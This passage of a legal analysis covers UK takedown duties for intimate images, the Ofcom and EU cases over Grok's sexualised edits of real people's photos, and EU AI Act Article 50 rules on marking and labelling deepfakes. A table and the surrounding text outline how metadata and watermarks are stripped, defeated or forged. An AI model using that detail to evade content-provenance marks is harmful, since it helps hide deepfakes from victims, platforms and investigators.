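Ministers can add further requirements by regulations. The provider may refuse to remove the content if it considers that it is not an intimate image in the legal sense, or that the person reporting is neither the subject nor acting for her. The legal definition comes from the English sharing offence, so the first ground also allows a provider to refuse if it concludes that the woman consented, and probably if a fake shows her in an ordinary bikini. The same definition applies to reports from Scotland and Northern Ireland.

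The duty extends to other content on the service that the provider identifies as "the same, or substantially the same", so a woman who reports one post should not have to report each repost of the same picture. A second fake made from the same original photo is arguably a different picture and would need its own report. She would also have to report copies on other platforms separately.

A provider that misses the deadline commits the new offence only if it then fails, without a reasonable excuse, to take particular steps that Ofcom orders in a final decision. Before issuing that decision, Ofcom must investigate and give the provider a chance to respond. Baroness Levitt told the Lords in the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament that senior executives could be personally liable. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) mentions imprisonment as well as fines. These penalties may influence a company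 with staff in London, but they are less of a threat to an anonymous operator overseas.

Ofcom promised to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect the duty. On 25 November, *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* (Ferguson, 2026) reported on that consultation. Until Ofcom finishes this work, providers have the wording of the Act but no recommended measures for meeting the deadline. Levitt also promised regulations that would let Ofcom require services to publish their average takedown times. Those figures would give the first good evidence of whether the duty works.

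The Act also includes powers to create an official register of intimate images, which could spare victims from reporting to each platform separately. These powers took effect on 29 June, but the register still depends on a scoping exercise and regulations. Ministers will be able to appoint a trusted flagger, most likely the Revenge Porn Helpline, and require platforms to share hashes with the register and remove the images it lists. Osborne Clarke notes that providers may have to pay fees towards the register and could face penalties of up to £3 million for non-compliance.

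### False reports

A fast takedown rule is open to abuse. A politician could report an embarrassing but newsworthy photograph, or a rival could report an adult performer's own videos and cut off her income. Platforms have a reason to comply with these reports, because leaving up an illegal image can lead to a fine from Ofcom, while removing a lawful one usually does them little harm.

The safeguards against malicious reports are modest. The declarations and contact details may put off casual abusers, but section 100 sets no penalty for lying in them and does not require proof of identity. A provider that doubts a report can refuse it, but has at most two days to decide. People can complain if a platform wrongly removes their posts, but only those who reported an image can use the Act's new expedited procedure. Levitt told the Lords that the government was strengthening safeguards against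 malicious reports, and ministers can do this through the power to add requirements for a valid report.

Stricter checks would also hurt victims, since few women would want to send their passport to a pornography site to have a fake removed. A platform can restore a lawful picture after a week, but an illegal one left up that long may have spread too far to recall. The Act is therefore right to favour removal for most reports. A wrong removal does real damage when the picture is a news photograph or an adult performer's work, so Ofcom could use its code to ask platforms to check those reports more closely within the 48 hours and offer a quick appeal afterwards.

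### Grok and the investigation of X

The largest test of the Act so far began in the last days of 2025, when many people used the Grok account on X to alter photographs of real people and spread the results there. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, and about a third of the more than 350 personalities identified were political figures.

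These figures cover public use of Grok during one holiday week, but they do not measure how many images were illegal. "Minimal attire" is not a legal category, the researchers could not know who had consented, and Google's Gemini model estimated the ages and identified the public figures.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Elon Musk, who owns X, responded that the UK wanted "any excuse for censorship". X later said it had taken measures to address the problem. The investigation continues because Ofcom is also examining whether X assessed the risk properly and protected its users at the time.

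On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had found that some accounts without age verification could, in certain circumstances, reach pornography on X. After X fixed the fault, which had no direct connection to Grok, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making any findings. It is still investigating the part about illegal content, including intimate images. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year, but it appears not to have issued a provisional or final decision by 5 December.

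Nearly eleven months is a long time to go without a provisional decision in a case that Ofcom called a matter of the highest priority. Ofcom has moved faster in other cases. In September it fined the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for failing to keep children out, and another £30,000 for not answering an information request on time. But it is fairly simple to establish whether a site has an effective age check. The case against X is harder because Ofcom must show what a proportionate response to Grok would have been and that X fell short of it, and it must expect a wealthy company to contest every step. Hash matching would have helped little, since Grok's images were new.

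### Chatbots outside the Act

Ofcom could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, which Musk's company xAI provided. Ofcom explained on 3 February that a chatbot is outside the Act if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is within the Act, the Act generally covers an image it makes without searching the internet only if users can share the image with other users of the service, or if the image is pornographic.

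The Act requires age checks for pornographic images. These keep children from seeing a fake nude but don't protect the woman it shows. The law could therefore treat the same picture from the same model differently depending on where it appeared. X had to deal with it as illegal content on its platform, but in a private chat Ofcom could enforce only the age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can investigate both cases. On 3 February it opened an investigation into whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

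The Crime and Policing Act does not close the gap by itself, but it lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act to cover illegal AI-generated content and the use of "AI services" to commit or facilitate priority offences. Osborne Clarke describe this as groundwork. In October, Ofcom decided against recommending chatbot content as a new category of content harmful to children, partly because future legislation might deal with it. The list of priority offences will matter a great deal, because a chatbot that makes a fake nude for one user helps him create an image he may never share. Duties tied only to the sharing offence would miss this central problem.

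### The European Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened its own case over Grok on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The case was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in chatbot out of their risk reports. The Commission may need much longer to decide. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), published the same day as Vergnolle's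 article, reports preliminary findings on scam advertisements in proceedings opened in April 2024.

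## Labelling deepfakes under Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act aims to stop synthetic media from deceiving people. Unlike the crimes, tool bans and takedown duties against intimate deepfakes, it applies regardless of what the media shows or whether the person shown agreed. It therefore covers a fake speech by a prime minister as well as a fake nude.

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers, who use AI for more than personal purposes, to tell people that a deepfake is artificial.

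### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or ..." and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition excludes text and pictures faked without AI.

In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission reads "existing" in this definition broadly, so that a realistic picture of someone who could plausibly exist is enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's reading would help against fraudsters who pose as invented people, but it strains the word "existing", and a company fined over a picture of an invented person would have a decent argument in court.

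Content can be a deepfake even if nobody intended to deceive. Deployers must consider everyone likely to see it, including children and elderly people, and it can be enough that some of them would believe it is real. An AI image of two real footballers outside a stadium is a deepfake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, because it would fool nobody. Correcting the colours of a real photograph or removing a passer-by from the background does not normally make it a deepfake.

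Whether content is a deepfake under the Act also depends on context. Cinema audiences, for instance, do not expect special effects to be real. A man who posts fake pornography to a forum devoted to fakes could likewise argue that it is not a deepfake because nobody there thinks it is real. The European Commission does not expect deployers to consider onward sharing beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. The picture can still humiliate the woman it shows, even if every member of the forum knows it is fake.

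### Marking by the provider

The marking duty applies to synthetic text, sound, images and video in general, not only to deepfakes, so an AI-made cartoon may need a mark even though it needs no label. Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, such as removing red-eye, or of other changes that do not substantially alter the original. The European Commission says that replacing a face or changing someone's body shape does require a mark. Digitally undressing a person surely does too.

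The provider must also make a means of detection available, since a hidden mark is useless if nobody can read it. The marking and detection methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The European Commission expects them to withstand ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, but its guidelines set no minimum detection rate, so regulators will have to decide how often a mark may fail.

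The EU's code of practice for Article 50 asks providers to combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks. *Transparency of AI-generated content*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that no single technique is currently enough to comply. The AI Act's recitals also mention fingerprints and logs. The code proposes an EU icon for the visible label, as Católica Law's *The Code of Practice for the Transparency of GenAI Content* (2026) notes.

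| Technique | How it works | What it can survive | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The provider attaches a record of the file's AI origin and signs it cryptographically | Copying the file unchanged | Taking a screenshot, or uploading to a site that strips metadata |
| Invisible watermark | The system slightly alters the pixels or sound in a pattern that a detector recognises | Mild compression, some cropping, often a screenshot | Heavy editing, or redrawing the image with another AI model |
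| Fingerprint or log | The provider keeps a hash or other record of each output and compares later files with it | Loss of the metadata and the watermark | Large edits, or a provider that keeps no records |
| Visible icon | The deployer puts a label where people can see it | Compression and screenshots | Cropping it out or painting over it |

Signed metadata is hard to forge but very easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove, though how much harder depends on its design and the attacker's skill. But someone who learns to imitate the watermark could add it to a genuine photograph and then dismiss the photograph as fake. Using both techniques therefore makes up for some of the weaknesses of each. Neither helps when a model runs on the user's own computer and the user can switch the marking off.

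A missing mark does not show that a picture is real. If employers or police officers come to think it does, a woman could find it harder to convince them that a nude image of her is fake once it has lost its marks.

### Labelling by the deployer

The deployer's label must be clear to people without special software, so the provider's hidden mark cannot replace it. It must appear by the time each person first sees or hears the deepfake. A notice in the terms of use is not enough. If people are likely to join a video halfway through, the European Commission wants the deployer to repeat the notice later where possible. The label must also meet any accessibility rules that apply to the content, such as those for people with disabilities.

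A lighter rule applies where the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a film with a digitally de-aged actor would not need a caption over the actor's face in every scene. "Evidently" means that the nature of the work must be obvious to the people who see it. The European Commission applies the ordinary rule to works that both inform and entertain.

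Deployers need not label a deepfake when the law authorises them to use it to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, and the marking duty has a matching exception. Public authorities other than the police can also rely on this exception, provided that the law sets out the purposes and safeguards. The law need not name the particular AI system.

### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Deployers must label deepfakes made on or after that date, but not earlier ones. EU Regulation 2026/1744 delayed only the duty to mark output, and only for generative systems placed on the market before 2 August. Under the new Article 111(4), providers of those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to mark their output from the start.

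The guidelines extend the four-month delay to systems "put into service" before August, which would include a tool that a company built only for its own use, but Article 111(4) mentions only systems placed on the market. The regulation prevails over the guidelines, so a company that left its in-house tool unmarked until December took a small legal risk.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is less than half the maximum for breaking the AI Act's ban on nudification tools. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, as it is under that ban. The lower figure also applies to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category, but not when they are fined for banned practices. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

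National authorities and the AI Office divide enforcement much as they do for the ban on nudification tools. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including the person shown in a deepfake, can complain.

### The code of practice

The code is voluntary. The Commission released the final version on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate.

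About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs among those that accepted the part on marking. Getty Images and Lufthansa accepted the part on labelling. Roughly half of the signatories are small, recent companies.

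Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance but does not guarantee it. Authorities will mainly check whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and they may count those commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign can use other methods, but the European Commission expects it to compare them with the code and to answer more requests for information. This approach should work well for large companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators, but it gives anonymous owners of nudification sites little reason to act.

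### A politician in an advertisement

A supermarket chain hires an advertising agency. One of the agency's animators uses a commercial AI system to make a realistic video of the finance minister praising the chain's prices in words the minister never said.

The provider of the AI system must ensure that the video carries a machine-readable mark. The agency, as the deployer, must label the video. The animator has no separate duty, because he works under the agency's instructions. The supermarket is not a deployer either, unless it also decides whether and how the agency uses AI. A platform that only shows the advertisement has no duty under Article 50, although the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

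The lighter rule for satire does not cover a realistic endorsement whose only purpose is to sell groceries. The agency could argue that the rule applied if the video were an obvious joke about the minister's budget, since one of the Commission's examples is a manipulated image that mocks a politician's decisions. The safest course is to keep a readable notice on screen throughout, because many people will start watching partway through.

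The label reduces the main danger to the public, because a viewer who reads it knows that the minister did not endorse anything. It does not give the agency permission to use his face, however, and he may still have claims under data protection law or national rules on the use of a person's image.

### A private individual's sexual deepfake

Labelling gives much less protection to a woman whose former boyfriend uses an AI system at home to make a sexual video of her, then posts it on social media. He earns nothing from it, so he is acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. That means he is not a deployer, and the labelling duty for deployers does not cover him. The European Commission specifically extends this exemption to people who spread their deepfakes on social media.

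A court might disagree with the Commission about the posting. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a similar exemption in data protection law does not cover publishing personal information on the open internet. Until a court applies that reasoning to the AI Act, the former boyfriend can rely on the Commission's reading.

The labelling duty adds almost no protection against non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Most people who make them are exempt. Someone who regularly sold them would be a deployer and would have to label them, but the AI Act's ban on nudification tools already forbids deployers to make them. Among sexual deepfakes, the duty mainly matters for studios that make synthetic scenes with their performers' agreement.

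Even if he added a label, it would not help the woman much. Her colleagues would still see a realistic sexual video of her that she had not agreed to. In England and Wales, he would commit the sharing offence with or without the words "made with AI" in the caption. The European Commission tells platforms to ignore marks and labels when they decide whether content is illegal.

### Can marking help the victim?

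The better argument for Article 50 is that the AI system's provider must still put a hidden mark in the video, because the former boyfriend's exemption does not extend to the provider. A platform could use software to check new uploads for both the mark and nudity, and send videos with both to a human reviewer. That could catch a fake that hash matching misses because nobody has reported it yet. The woman could also use the mark to help prove to her employer that the video is fake, and the police might be able to tell from it which system produced the video.

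The mark on a deepfake would not give investigators its creator's name. The European Commission says that, for data protection reasons, providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. Investigators would have to ask the provider for its account records, which it may not have kept. The Commission's limit is sensible because a mark that identified every user would also expose journalists and dissidents who publish lawful AI images anonymously.

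The bigger weakness is that the people most likely to make deepfake intimate images can choose tools that don't mark their output. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to someone who publishes only a model without the rest of a working system. It also doesn't prohibit platforms from removing metadata on upload. Marking will probably help most with fakes from mainstream chatbots, whose providers have the means to comply, and much less with those from dedicated nudification sites.

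### The position in the UK

The UK appears to have no comparable general duty to label synthetic media. The platform duties in the Online Safety Act apply to intimate deepfakes whether or not they are labelled.

British companies may have to follow Article 50. It applies to providers outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market, and to deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see the output. The European Commission gives the example of posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet. A London agency that put the finance minister's video on an open website would therefore need to label it, even if the supermarket had no shops outside Britain.
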